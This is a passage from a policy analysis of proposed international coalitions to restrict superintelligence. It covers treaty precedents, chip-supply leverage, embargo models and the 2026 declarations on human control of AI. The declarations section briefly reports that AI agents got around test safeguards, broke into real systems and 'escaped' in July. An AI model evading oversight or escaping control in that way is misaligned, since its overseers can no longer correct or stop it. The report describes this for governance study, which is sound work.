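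Supporters of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons hope that the stigma it creates will have an effect over time. Some investors, including the Dutch pension fund ABP, have stopped financing companies that make nuclear weapons. But the nuclear powers are all modernising or enlarging their arsenals, and there is no sign that the treaty has made any of them hesitate.

A treaty's rule for entry into force can give individual countries a veto, or it can let the treaty take effect without the countries that matter most. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests cannot take effect until 44 named countries ratify it, including the United States, China, India, Pakistan and North Korea, and thirty years later it is still not in force. The treaty banning nuclear weapons counted every state equally, so no single country could block it, but it could take effect without any nuclear-armed state.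 The Montreal Protocol required ratification by countries that together accounted for a large share of world consumption of the chemicals it controlled, so most countries could not block it alone.

### Where a minority had leverage

The entries in this table are judgements about what gave each group influence and what happened to the strongest country it was trying to change.

| | What outsiders could lose | Founders' position | Effect on the strongest outsider |
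|---|---|---|---|
| **Montreal Protocol** | Trade in the chemicals, later aid | Most of world consumption | China joined once there was a fund |
| **CoCom** | Advanced technology | Most of the leading producers | Slower Soviet computing, no disarmament |
| **Nuclear Suppliers Group** | Reactors, fuel and equipment | Most of the main exporters | India ran short of uranium but kept its bombs |
| **Proliferation Security Initiative** | Particular cargoes | Strong navies, then major ship registries | Little visible effect on China |
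| **Landmine ban** | Reputation | Few major military powers | The United States limited its use, Russia did not |
| **Nuclear weapons ban** | Reputation, some investment | No nuclear-armed states | None visible |

Only CoCom seriously constrained a great power against its will. Its members made goods the Soviet Union could not soon make for itself, and they did not need Soviet consent to withhold them. The controls slowed the Soviet Union but did not change its aims. They also depended on the United States, which could punish allies that violated them.

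Trade penalties can go further and persuade outsiders to accept a limit, as long as the limit hurts them less than the penalty would. This was possible with refrigerants because other chemicals could replace them. India endured 34 years of restrictions, and North Korea has put up with much worse, because nothing replaces a nuclear weapon. Nordhaus's failed $100 club is a milder example of the same problem. A government that expected a decisive military advantage from a forbidden technology would not give it up to avoid a 4% tariff, and perhaps not to avoid a complete trade embargo.

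Treaties that rely on norms mostly bind governments that already agree, but they can slightly change what states that haven't joined do, particularly democracies, if the weapon is not very important. The landmine ban lost members when a threatening neighbour made mines seem important again.

It is less clear what a coalition could do without a great power. In 2008 Austria, Ireland and New Zealand could each have vetoed India's exemption from the nuclear export rules, but they gave way under American pressure. Allies had been firmer in 1982, when the United States tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. Britain, France, West Germany and Italy told their companies to honour the contracts, and President Reagan lifted the sanctions within five months. The European governments acted together to defend their own trade, and the United States needed their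 cooperation to enforce its policy because their factories made the equipment.

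## Proposed coalitions against superintelligence

AI companies in the United States and China depend on machines, chips and chemicals from other countries, much as the Soviet gas pipeline depended on European factories. Several proposed coalitions against superintelligence would use that dependence, and they differ mainly in who would start them.

The agreement proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would begin with the United States and China. A middle-power agreement proposed in 2025 would instead begin with states such as Canada, Germany and Japan, which have economic or diplomatic weight but do not lead in AI. A later proposal, the Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, would begin with European countries and pool computing power under an international body.

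| | Founders | Entry rule | Pressure on outsiders | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MIRI agreement** | United States and China | Both must take part | No chips, no market for their AI, sanctions, force | Neither founder wants it yet |
| **Middle-power agreement** | Any states, without waiting for a superpower | Members hold 20% of world GDP and 20% of world population | Export controls rising to economic isolation, then a claimed right of self-defence | Members rely on the states they would punish |
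| **Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy** | France, Britain, the EU or any willing group | None fixed, and three small countries could start | Market restrictions, sabotage, threats of missile strikes | Europe would have to threaten its own protector |

### A coalition led by the United States and China

In May 2025 the United States had about 75% of the combined performance of the world's AI chip clusters and China had 15%, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power*. If those shares still hold, a coalition of the two would start with about 90% of the world's AI computing power, and its main task abroad would be to keep the other 10% from growing.

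Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, members would normally approve sales of AI chips to one another and refuse them to outsiders. The United States and China would both have to approve every sale of chip-making machines, even to another member, because a country could join, build up a chip industry and then leave.

The draft also restricts ordinary chips. Members would need permission to sell non-members any chip made with 28-nanometre or more advanced technology, or the machines that make such chips. Manufacturers have used 28-nanometre technology since about 2011, and the rule would cover the main processors in phones and laptops. A country that stayed out could therefore lose access to much more than AI, a far heavier penalty than the trade ban in the Montreal Protocol.

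Non-members could still rent chips in members' data centres, where inspectors would watch for forbidden training, but members could also withdraw this access. Under MIRI's proposal, members could use the coalition's computing clusters for socially useful work, and richer members would help poorer ones with the cost of joining.

MIRI expects chips already outside the coalition to wear out or become obsolete, but this would take a long time. At a hypothetical failure rate of 10% a year, 59% would still work after five years. MIRI therefore considers it vital that every country with a very large number of advanced chips join.

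The agreement's ban on funding, teaching or otherwise assisting forbidden research would also apply to members' citizens and companies abroad. A bank in a member state, for example, could not lend to a foreign laboratory that did such work. MIRI also proposes paying former AI developers to do safer research, to make them harder for outsiders to hire. Even if 5,000 researchers received $1 million a year each, the $5 billion cost would be less than 1% of what five American technology companies planned to invest in 2026.

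MIRI acknowledges several problems with an agreement that only some states join. The first members would have the most outsiders to monitor and the fewest partners to share the cost. Companies in non-member states could undercut companies that obeyed the rules, and would lobby their governments to stay out. The non-member companies would keep the profits if they came close to superintelligence safely, but could not pay for the damage if they failed. A member could also hide its forbidden research in a non-member's territory.

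Taiwan makes most of the processors, but China would not let it sign as a state. Scher and colleagues propose copying Taiwan's arrangement for nuclear inspections. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it says it follows the treaty's principles, and it admits international inspectors under a three-way agreement with the United States and the IAEA.

These tools would work well against a medium-sized country but would be useless against the United States or China if either refused to join. The middle-power agreement starts from that problem.

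### The wager that middle powers face

A middle power has little chance of building superintelligence first, and cannot by itself make a superpower stop developing it. *Modeling the Geopolitics of AI Development* calls its remaining option the "Vassal's Wager", which is to ally with one superpower and hope that superpower wins.

An ally that relies on its patron to win the race gets what it wants only if the patron builds superintelligence before its rival, keeps control of it, avoids a major war along the way and then respects the ally's independence. With illustrative odds of 50% for the first condition and 80% for each of the other three, the ally's chance of success is about one in four. The ally would have little influence over any of these conditions, and no recourse if the patron broke its word.

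Chatham House is more positive about aligning with a superpower. It calls the United Arab Emirates a valued partner of the United States and points out that aligned states get advanced models without paying to develop them. This describes today's AI market well but is less reassuring about superintelligence, because a country that had it might no longer need Emirati money.

### The middle-power agreement

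Members of the middle-power agreement would try to stop everyone from building superintelligence, including the superpowers. They would accept limits and inspections like those in the MIRI agreement, and put growing pressure on outsiders to accept them too:

1. Members restrict exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders, and imports of outsiders' AI services.
2. If an outsider's research crosses an agreed red line, they tighten the export controls and add targeted sanctions.
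3. If the research becomes more dangerous, they impose a broad trade embargo.
4. They then cut the country off from their economies completely.
5. In extreme cases, they treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence.

Coalition members would agree beforehand which research triggers which penalty, and would all impose it at the same time. A non-member would know what to expect, and would have to spread any retaliation across the whole group.

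The last step has the same legal weakness as the MIRI agreement's clause on force, since training a model is not an armed attack. It is also hard to believe, because few middle powers could strike a data centre in Nevada or Inner Mongolia. Those with nuclear weapons could threaten to use them, but it would be unclear when a nuclear threat over a training run applied, and carrying it out would be catastrophic.

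The agreement would take effect once its members held at least 20% of world GDP and 20% of world population. Until then, states could sign without giving anything up or angering a superpower. The EU and India alone would meet both thresholds, with about 21% of world GDP and 23% of world population. Without India, the population threshold would be much harder to meet. The EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Canada together produce more than a quarter of world GDP but have only about 9% of world population, so they would also need several large developing countries, such as Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil.

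Neither test measures power over the chip supply. The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan could do the most to stop the production of advanced chips, but together they have about 7% of the world's economic output and less than 3% of its population. An AI agreement could instead follow the Montreal Protocol's approach and take effect only once it had been joined by states that supplied, say, two-thirds of the world's advanced chip-making equipment.

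### The hoped-for tipping point

As the coalition grew, staying outside would do more harm to a country, until even the superpowers preferred to join. In a simple model of how suddenly this could happen, a superpower loses one point for every 1% of the world economy that isolates it. China would give up its programme to avoid losing 30 points, and the United States to avoid losing 45.

A coalition with 29% of the world economy would bring in neither China nor the United States, but one with 30% would bring in China, which produces about 17% of world output. The enlarged coalition would then have 47%, enough to bring in the United States too.

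If superintelligence seemed close and each superpower were willing to accept a loss of 60 points to get it, all the other countries together could not deter either one, because they produce only about 57% of world output. The design relies on economic pressure working early, since a superpower that believes it is about to win may put up with complete isolation.

A superpower that expected to lose the race to superintelligence would have the strongest reason to join the coalition first, because the coalition would then direct all its pressure at the other superpower. China is currently more likely to be in that position, so America's allies could end up joining China in an embargo against the country that defends them.

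### Pooling computing power

The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy would let AI development continue under joint control. Members would gather most of the chips used for advanced AI in a few secure places, under an International Organization Controlling Compute Resources. Only this body could supervise AI development that used more than a set amount of computing power. Members would use its models for approved purposes and share the resulting technologies.

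The proposal takes the European Coal and Steel Community as its model. France proposed the Community in May 1950, six countries signed its treaty in April 1951, and its institutions were working by the summer of 1952. Rivals can therefore pool an important industry quickly, but the six were not trying to restrain a superpower. The United States supported the project, and West Germany had a strong reason to join because the Allies still controlled its heavy industry.

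Members could vote to pause AI development against the organisation's wishes. About 30% of them could also switch off a dangerous site remotely. This low threshold should stop a few friendly states from protecting a reckless project, but it would give minorities great power. In an organisation of up to 90 countries with one vote each, the EU's 27 members could shut down another member's data centres. The United States and China would be unlikely to accept that.

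To press outsiders to join, France and Britain would strengthen their nuclear forces and warn, in deliberately vague terms, that building AI able to automate AI research threatened their security if done outside a common framework. If warnings failed, they could escalate from market restrictions to cyberattacks, sabotage and finally missile strikes on data centres. This is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction with weaker states making the threats, so there is even more reason to doubt that the threats would deter anyone. The proposal's author is unsure whether it would do more good than harm.

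The pool would also start small. In July 2026 the European Commission invited bids for up to seven very large AI data centres, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). The Commission hopes to attract about €30 billion in public and private money for them. That is roughly 5% of the more than $700 billion that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle were expected to invest in 2026 alone.

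### What middle powers could withhold

Much of the chip industry lies outside the United States and China. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* describes Japan as the leader in ultra-pure materials and critical machinery, and lists Canada, Norway, Australia, Chile and Brazil among the sources of raw materials. Japan makes about 75% of high-end photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that chip factories need, according to *The two-sided chip-chokepoint war*, an unsigned web page. The most advanced machines from the Dutch company ASML depend on mirrors from Zeiss and lasers from Trumpf, both German companies.

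The times in the table are rough estimates of how long an embargo would take to hurt.

| Supplier | What it could withhold | When the loss would bite |
|---|---|---|
| **Japan** | Photoresist, other chemicals, silicon wafers | Weeks to months, as factories used up their stocks |
| **Netherlands** | Repairs and spare parts for ASML's machines | Months, as machines broke down |
| **Taiwan** | Most of the world's advanced processors | Months, after chips already in production had shipped |
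| **South Korea** | Most high-bandwidth memory | Months, though the American company Micron could supply some |
| **Netherlands and Germany** | New ASML machines | A year or more, because existing factories would keep running |
| **Canada, Australia and others** | Raw materials | Perhaps years, because buyers could find other sellers |

A coalition may gain more leverage by withholding engineers and spare parts than by withholding chipmaking machines. ASML makes only about 70 of its most advanced machines a year, and its staff work alongside customers to keep them running. Some of that work takes years of practice, so a factory could not easily replace ASML's engineers.

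### What an embargo would achieve

An embargo would stop a superpower from importing more chips but would leave it with those it already had. The United States already has far more than a million H100-equivalents, easily enough to repeat the largest training runs of 2026. It also makes some advanced chips in Arizona, so an embargo would not cut off its supply completely.

The loss would show up as slower growth. Suppose that America's stock of chips would otherwise double each year while algorithms became three times as efficient. Its effective computing power would grow sixfold a year. Under a complete embargo, with 10% of chips failing each year, it would still grow 2.7 times a year from better algorithms. If g is the yearly growth, the time to reach a hundredfold increase is

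ln 100 / ln g

This comes to 2.6 years without the embargo and 4.6 years with it, a gain of about two years. If automated research made algorithms nine times as efficient each year, the embargo would gain only about seven months. The growth rates are illustrative, but middle powers' control over chips loses value as AI takes over more research.

Two extra years could still matter a great deal. Amodei hopes for that much time, and negotiators could use it too. An embargo is much better suited to delaying superintelligence than to preventing it permanently.

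Restricting exports would also encourage the target to make its own supplies. *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026) recounts that South Korea developed domestic producers of chip-making chemicals after Japan restricted exports of them in 2019. China has never been able to buy ASML's most advanced machines, but ORF Middle East's *ASML Bottleneck* cites a December 2025 Reuters report that China had built a prototype of its own. The prototype was not yet commercially viable, but it suggests that ASML's monopoly may not last.

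### How Washington and Beijing could retaliate

The Netherlands has already tested its leverage against the United States, with discouraging results. From 2022 to 2024, Washington pressed the Dutch government to stop ASML from selling China an older type of machine that can still make fairly advanced chips. For *Challenges to Chokepoints*, Dylan interviewed senior former officials from both countries to find out how much leverage ASML gave the Dutch in these talks.

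The Dutch waited until June 2023 to impose export controls on ASML's chipmaking machines and let some shipments continue until January 2024, but they had agreed on this timetable with the United States in advance. They revoked licences soon after American officials objected to the number of machines reaching China. The United States could also have imposed its own rules from the start, because ASML's machines contain American technology, including a light source made in San Diego. One official called this option a "pistol on the table".

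None of the American officials told Dylan that they had held back for fear of Dutch retaliation. They held back mainly because the Biden administration valued its alliances, and a less patient administration would have had little reason to wait.

Dylan concludes that a middle power has real leverage only if it controls something the leading power cannot easily replace, would lose less than the leading power from a cut-off, and could survive retaliation for long enough. The Netherlands meets the first condition but probably not the other two.

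A coalition could help cover lost sales. ASML's total sales were about €28 billion in 2024, and members with 20% of world GDP could replace all of that income for about 0.13% of their combined output. Replacing American chip-design software, cloud services or troops would be harder. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, which control some of the most important parts of the chip supply chain, all rely on the United States for protection against a nuclear-armed neighbour.

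Brookings expects even a much milder coalition, formed only to make its members less dependent, could provoke Washington. The United States could attach conditions to sales of AI chips, tighten its cloud contracts, impose tariffs on semiconductors or use its military alliances to discourage members. It can also cut off foreigners' access to AI models, as it did in June 2026 when it ordered Anthropic to stop them from using two of its models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality quickly enough, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the order.

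The United States has also been drawing these suppliers into its own group. Japan, South Korea and the EU have joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains that had 24 signatories by September 2026. The Netherlands has joined too, according to Tom's Hardware's *US secures Netherlands for Pax Silica alliance in key win*. According to a draft State Department letter that Reuters reported in August, members could not also belong to "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with America's. The immediate target was a rival Chinese organisation, but the wording could also cover a coalition against superintelligence. The proposed MATCH Act would go further, and could cut companies such as ASML off from American parts, software and customers if they ignored limits on business with China.

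China's strongest reply would be to withhold materials. Modern Diplomacy's *The Tech Cold War* (2026) describes China's dominance of rare earths as a source of American anxiety, and most middle powers depend on them too. In December 2024, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. These materials are used in electronics and weapons.

China has applied this kind of pressure to a single European country. In September 2025 the Dutch government issued an order taking control of important decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, carmakers began to run short of simple chips, and the Dutch government suspended the order within two months.

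### Whether the coalition would hold

A superpower would probably deal with the coalition's members separately. It could offer Japan a trade deal, threaten South Korea with tariffs and remind Taiwan that it depends on the superpower for weapons. The first version of the middle-power agreement has no defence against this tactic, though its designers have since suggested heavy penalties for members that desert. They also think only governments that truly fear superintelligence would resist such offers and threats.

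A chip factory needs every one of its essential supplies, so a single determined member of the coalition could seriously disrupt production by withholding one. If the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan each had a 30% chance of withstanding American pressure, and their decisions were independent, there would be a 76% chance that at least one did.

The four countries' decisions would not really be independent, since the same president could threaten them all. The last holdout would also face all the retaliation alone. A shared fund, stockpiles of essential goods and a promise to retaliate together would make desertion less tempting. Members would need to set these up before the first embargo, because a country under attack cannot wait for its partners to negotiate a rescue.

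### Whether restraint would help the reckless

If only careful countries stop, careless ones are more likely to build superintelligence first. MIRI concedes that this could happen if only some countries join its proposed agreement. The agreement's best protection is its founders' control of chips, which would leave any outsider far behind.

Middle powers would give up less than the leading states by stopping work on superintelligence, because they are behind in developing it. Britain is a partial exception, since Google DeepMind is headquartered in London and a British ban would apply to its work there. Google could move much of that work to California, so the ban's main effect might be to send researchers abroad.

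The greater danger is that an embargo would slow the two superpowers unequally. American companies buy most of their processors from Taiwan, while China already does without many of the best foreign tools. Suppose an embargo on both left the American stock shrinking by 10% a year while China's grew by 50% from its own factories. China would catch up in a little over three years if the United States started with the five-to-one lead in the Council on Foreign Relations' figures, or a little over four if it started with the nine-to-one lead that Parrack estimates.

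The coalition could reduce this risk by denying China the things it still imports, such as Japanese chemicals and parts for older Dutch machines. It would have to adjust the penalties so that neither superpower gained on the other, which would be difficult to calculate, and Washington would suspect any penalties that hurt America more. Inspections would help, because each superpower would want proof that the embargo was slowing its rival.

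### Trading leverage for access

Some advisers want middle powers to use their position to get advanced AI rather than stop it. Forethought, a research organisation, expects American companies to build superintelligence and leave other countries far behind. But it argues that the United States needs its allies' help to beat China, so the allies could demand the same access to AI that American companies and armed forces have. They could increase their bargaining power by hosting data centres and investing in AI companies. If the United States refused, they could threaten to sell their chips and equipment to China.

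Under Forethought's plan, the allies would later demand switches that could disable American data centres if the United States broke the deal. They would also insist that the superintelligence be designed to refuse any order to crush other countries. If the United States seemed about to dominate the world, they should ask for a pause, but Forethought regards this as a stopgap because it expects someone to build superintelligence eventually.

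Brookings and Liu give more cautious advice. Brookings recommends that Europe, Japan and South Korea jointly buy AI for hospitals, power grids and railways, where buyers care about who controls a system as well as its price. It warns them not to use their place in the chip supply chain as a weapon, because this would invite the confrontation they want to avoid. Liu favours small, trusted coalitions whose members make different parts of the same technology.

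A government could follow this advice without breaking with the United States, and the suspension of Anthropic's models in June gives it a good reason to seek secure access. But a guaranteed share in a superintelligence is worth nothing if its makers lose control of it. Forethought also recognises that a binding promise not to crush other countries would require the United States to give up power permanently to an AI it could not retrain or switch off.

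The two strategies also depend on the same leverage, and using it to bargain for access can undermine an embargo. A country whose hospitals and factories run on American AI has more to lose from an embargo on the United States, and a threat to supply China would speed up China's side of the race. A government that has not chosen between the strategies could still stockpile essential parts, buy jointly with its neighbours and make sure it can switch between AI suppliers. These precautions would improve its position in a negotiation over access and help it survive retaliation if it later joined an embargo.

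## The coalition for human control of AI and what its members have promised

In the autumn of 2026, at least 24 countries signed one or both of two declarations on keeping advanced AI under human control, and Britain proposed a third text for 2027. All three would commit governments to much less than the coalitions that researchers have designed. None would limit how capable a model may become or ban superintelligence, and no government has joined a coalition to ban it.

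| Text | Date in 2026 | Countries | Other signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Call for Control of Frontier AI Models**, first version | 21 September | Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates | European Commission |
| **Paris declaration**, first list | 9 November | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway | Ten companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere, Hugging Face, Sakana AI, Synthesia, Domyn and Black Forest Labs) and four research and policy groups |
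| **Paris declaration**, later list | 10 November | The same six, with Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone | The same companies except Sakana AI |
| **Manchester Compact** | Proposed 30 November | None yet | None yet |

Published counts of the Call's signatories differ. According to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), 22 leaders from 20 countries signed the first version. There were more leaders than countries because Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission and Finland's president and prime minister both signed. A day later, Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) counted 21 countries. Aguirre's figure of 22 countries is probably a count of leaders.

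### What alarmed the governments

The leaders who signed the Call wrote that AI systems had recently got around safeguards during tests and broken into real computer systems. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July was one such case. According to the UN, its scientific panel on AI warned in June that the technology could "cause catastrophic harm". On 21 September, the day the Call came out, the panel said that current safeguards were "unravelling", according to Aguirre.

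Warnings from inside the industry mattered too. In early September Evan Hubinger, who leads a research team at Anthropic, wrote on X about the dangers of developing AI so rapidly. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, was soon in close contact with other leaders about AI. He argued in an interview that governments would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of their products (Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026)). Støre and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched the Call five days after the interview.

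Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, briefed the UN Security Council on 23 September. They asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. The Paris declaration mentions the briefing, which came too late to influence the Call. The executives wanted much the same things as the governments, perhaps because these measures are practical and perhaps because they would require little of the companies.

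In Britain, the AI Security Institute briefed Prime Minister Andy Burnham on the growing risks, and he asked it to publish a letter about them on 30 November. Two days earlier, he had spoken to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind (UK Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026)). Burnham told members of parliament that self-improving AI "has come a lot closer in recent months" (CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026)).

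In March, Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argued that rapid progress towards global rules might become politically possible only in a crisis. Events since then fit that argument fairly well. The July escape was alarming enough to produce a declaration within three months, but no signatory accepted a binding limit.

### The Call for Control

The Call is about a page long, and its signatories promise nothing specific. In the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), they make three requests:

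- companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and evaluation by independent experts with enough access to assess the risks
- governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation
- UN member states should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross certain capability thresholds

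The first request is odd because companies cannot make a test mandatory for one another. That requires a law, which the signatories do not promise to pass. Testing before deployment would also do little about an accident like the one in July, which happened during a test. It also might not cover a model that a company never releases but uses to develop its successors, which is the kind of model that most worries people who want a ban.

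The third request comes closest to a treaty. A ban would need common standards, a way to verify them and thresholds at which states must act, and the signatories now say all three are worth exploring. But they do not say what the thresholds would be, who would decide that a model had crossed one, or what states would do once they met. A government could honour the request by discussing an institution and deciding against it.

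Even a weak institution could become important later. The International Atomic Energy Agency opened in 1957, 13 years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect and gave it most of its inspection work. An AI agency could likewise develop methods and hire staff before states agreed on what it should enforce.

However, an institution made up only of the Call's signatories could inspect data centres with at most about a tenth of the world's AI computing power. The United States and China have the other 90% or so, by the Council on Foreign Relations' figures for 2025, and the institution would have to rely on them for information about it.

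### The Paris declaration

President Emmanuel Macron of France brought governments and companies together on 9 November, and both signed the resulting declaration, which the French presidency published as the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). It is longer than the Call for Control and contains some actual promises. In the version on the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), these are the firmest:

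- the signatories will publish the findings of their evaluations in a standard format, leaving out sensitive material, and create a public repository
- developers will disclose their models' abilities, limitations and known risks
- developers will build mechanisms for shutting down models under their control, including during training and internal use
- governments will give whistleblowers confidential channels and protect them from retaliation

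The shutdown promise goes further than the Call because it covers unreleased models. But the declaration does not specify when a developer must shut a model down, and a shutdown mechanism helps only if someone notices the problem. OpenAI, which signed, had taken nearly two weeks to discover its agents' escape. The promise also excludes models outside a developer's control, such as those people have already downloaded or stolen.

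The promise to protect whistleblowers could be the most useful one for a future treaty, because employees are among the best sources of information about secret projects. Governments could write this protection into law without waiting for the United States or China, but it would do the most good in those two countries, and neither has signed.

Other passages give companies a lot of leeway. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", but the declaration does not say who decides what is appropriate. The signatories also commit to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised. In a country without such standards, a developer would have nothing to comply with. The United States has no federal law setting such standards, and the strongest proposals are still before Congress.

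In several places the signatories only acknowledge a problem. For example, they acknowledge the danger of abliteration, a technique for removing a downloadable model's trained tendency to refuse harmful requests, but do not promise to prevent it. They also see value in sharing information about serious incidents quickly and in exploring whether a new mechanism would help.

The official texts differ slightly. In the French and Dutch versions, the signatories agree that results are urgently needed in "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification". The Prime Minister of Canada's version, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), leaves out verification. This makes little practical difference, since no version sets up a way to check whether signatories keep their promises.

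US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting, but the United States did not sign. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that China, Google and Meta did not sign either. Google's absence leaves a large gap because it is one of the three leading American developers.

About 60 countries and organisations, including China and India, endorsed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI in Paris in February 2025. The United States and Britain did not sign, and Britain complained that the statement did not go far enough on national security, according to ThePrint's *Sharpening divide over global governance of AI palpable* (2025). The 2026 declaration covers the risks from advanced models much more fully and has far fewer signatories, though Britain is one of them.

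### The Manchester Compact

Burnham wants the G20, which brings together the world's largest economies, to agree a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. No text exists yet. He has proposed four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in
- developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly
- independent experts can check how developers are managing those risks
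- AI serves science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it

The second and third guardrails largely repeat the two declarations. The first could be much stricter, because a government that applied it literally would have to forbid superintelligence until researchers solved the alignment problem. But Burnham's government declined to support a ban in September, so it presumably does not read the guardrail that way.

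The effect of the first guardrail depends on who has the burden of proof. If developers had to show that people could control a system before building it, the guardrail would work as a conditional ban. If governments had to show that a system was out of control before they could intervene, developers could keep going until something went wrong. British negotiators could change the compact's meaning more by settling who has the burden of proof than by adding a fifth guardrail.

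### How much weight the signatories have

The middle-power agreement's 20% rule roughly indicates how strong a coalition the signatories could form, although none of them has agreed to put economic pressure on the superpowers. The shares below come from International Monetary Fund and United Nations estimates for 2025.

| Group | Share of world GDP | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|
| Eight EU members that signed the first version of the Call | 8% | 2% |
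| Twelve other countries that signed it | 7% | 4% |
| **All 20 first signatories** | **15%** | **6%** |
| The twelve others and the whole EU | 25% | 9% |
| The same, with Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone | 32% | 12% |
| **Needed for the middle-power agreement** | **20%** | **20%** |

The first 20 signatories fail both the economic test and the population test. Stanciuc later counted 21, but the extra country would not have changed the result, because the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not joined at the time of that count. If the whole EU joined, the group would easily pass the economic test but would have less than half the population it needed.

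Counting the whole EU as part of the coalition is generous. Von der Leyen signed for the Commission, but 19 of the 27 member states did not sign the first version themselves, and member states largely control their own foreign policy. But the EU does have common trade rules, so the Commission's support would be valuable if the coalition considered trade restrictions.

Even the largest group in the table would need another 8% of the world's people. India alone could supply more than twice that. The Call gives developing countries some reason to join, because its signatories want to avoid widening the gap in access to AI's benefits. A fund to pay for that access would be more persuasive, as the Montreal Protocol's fund was.

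The signatories look stronger when judged by their control over chips. The Netherlands and Germany signed the Call, and Japan signed in Paris, but Taiwan and South Korea are on neither list. Three of the countries that could do the most to disrupt chip production have therefore endorsed human control of AI, though none has offered to withhold anything to support it.

### How the texts compare with binding law

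Some international rules on AI are legally binding. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. States outside Europe can join, and the United States signed under President Biden. The convention takes effect once five signatories ratify it, including at least three Council members.

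States that ratify the convention must ensure that AI use respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must assess the risks and consider whether to suspend or ban uses they think incompatible with those values. But the convention exempts most research on systems not yet available for use. It also does not cover national defence, and members need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, so a secret military project to build superintelligence could fall entirely outside it.

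The EU's AI Act is far more useful as leverage, because it applies to any company that sells a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk. Its developer must test the model, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand that a company restrict a model's sale in the EU or withdraw the model, and can fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

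Exclusion from the market would usually cost a company more than a fine. For example, a company that earns $50 billion a year, a fifth of it in the EU, could be fined at most $1.5 billion, but losing its EU customers would cost it $10 billion every year.

The EU's rules also spread beyond its members. Norway, which is in the EU's single market but not in the EU, is due to adopt the AI Act, according to Havtil's *EU AI collaboration under the spotlight in Norway*. If Britain, Japan, Canada and the Call's other signatories adopted similar rules, a developer that refused to comply could lose access to almost a third of the world economy. These countries could do this through ordinary consumer protection law, without having to embargo anyone's chips.

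| | Legally binding | Outside testing | Who could stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Call for Control** | No | Requested | Nobody |
| **Paris declaration** | No | Promised "where appropriate" | The developer |
| **Manchester Compact** | Undecided | Proposed | Undecided |
| **Council of Europe convention** | Yes, on states that ratify it | Each state decides | Each state, for uses it considers incompatible with human rights |
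| **EU AI Act** | Yes | The Commission can evaluate models | The Commission, within the EU |

Control over a market does not stop a company from building superintelligence. The AI Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on sale. A developer could keep its most powerful model off the European market and still use it in California to design the next one.

European governments also need the products they would be excluding. When the US government made Anthropic suspend two models in June, Zach Meyers of CERRE, a Brussels think tank, told SecurityWeek that cut-off countries could find themselves in "an extremely vulnerable position". A coalition that shut out the leading American models would put itself in the same position, and its companies would have to compete with rivals elsewhere that still had access to them.

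### What campaigners wanted instead

Campaigners welcomed the governments' concern but wanted limits. Aguirre called the world leaders' warnings inspiring but complained that the situation "requires practical solutions". A week after the Call, his colleague Mark Brakel responded by demanding that governments press companies to immediately limit AI's role in improving itself. More than 60 organisations and experts went further and asked for a worldwide moratorium on frontier AI (Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*).

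The French safety group CeSIA said the Paris declaration was too weak to be effective, according to Stanciuc. The companies had promised outside tests and shutdown mechanisms, but they had not agreed on how much risk was too much. Without a shared limit, two companies could find the same danger in their models, report it in the same standard format, and make opposite decisions about whether to continue.

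These criticisms describe the texts fairly, but a declaration with firm limits would probably have attracted fewer signatures, and perhaps none from the companies. Weak declarations can also lead to strong treaties if someone sets a deadline, as Canada did when it gave governments just over a year to complete the landmine ban. Neither the Call nor the Paris declaration contains any deadlines.

### Whether Britain can lead without Washington and Beijing

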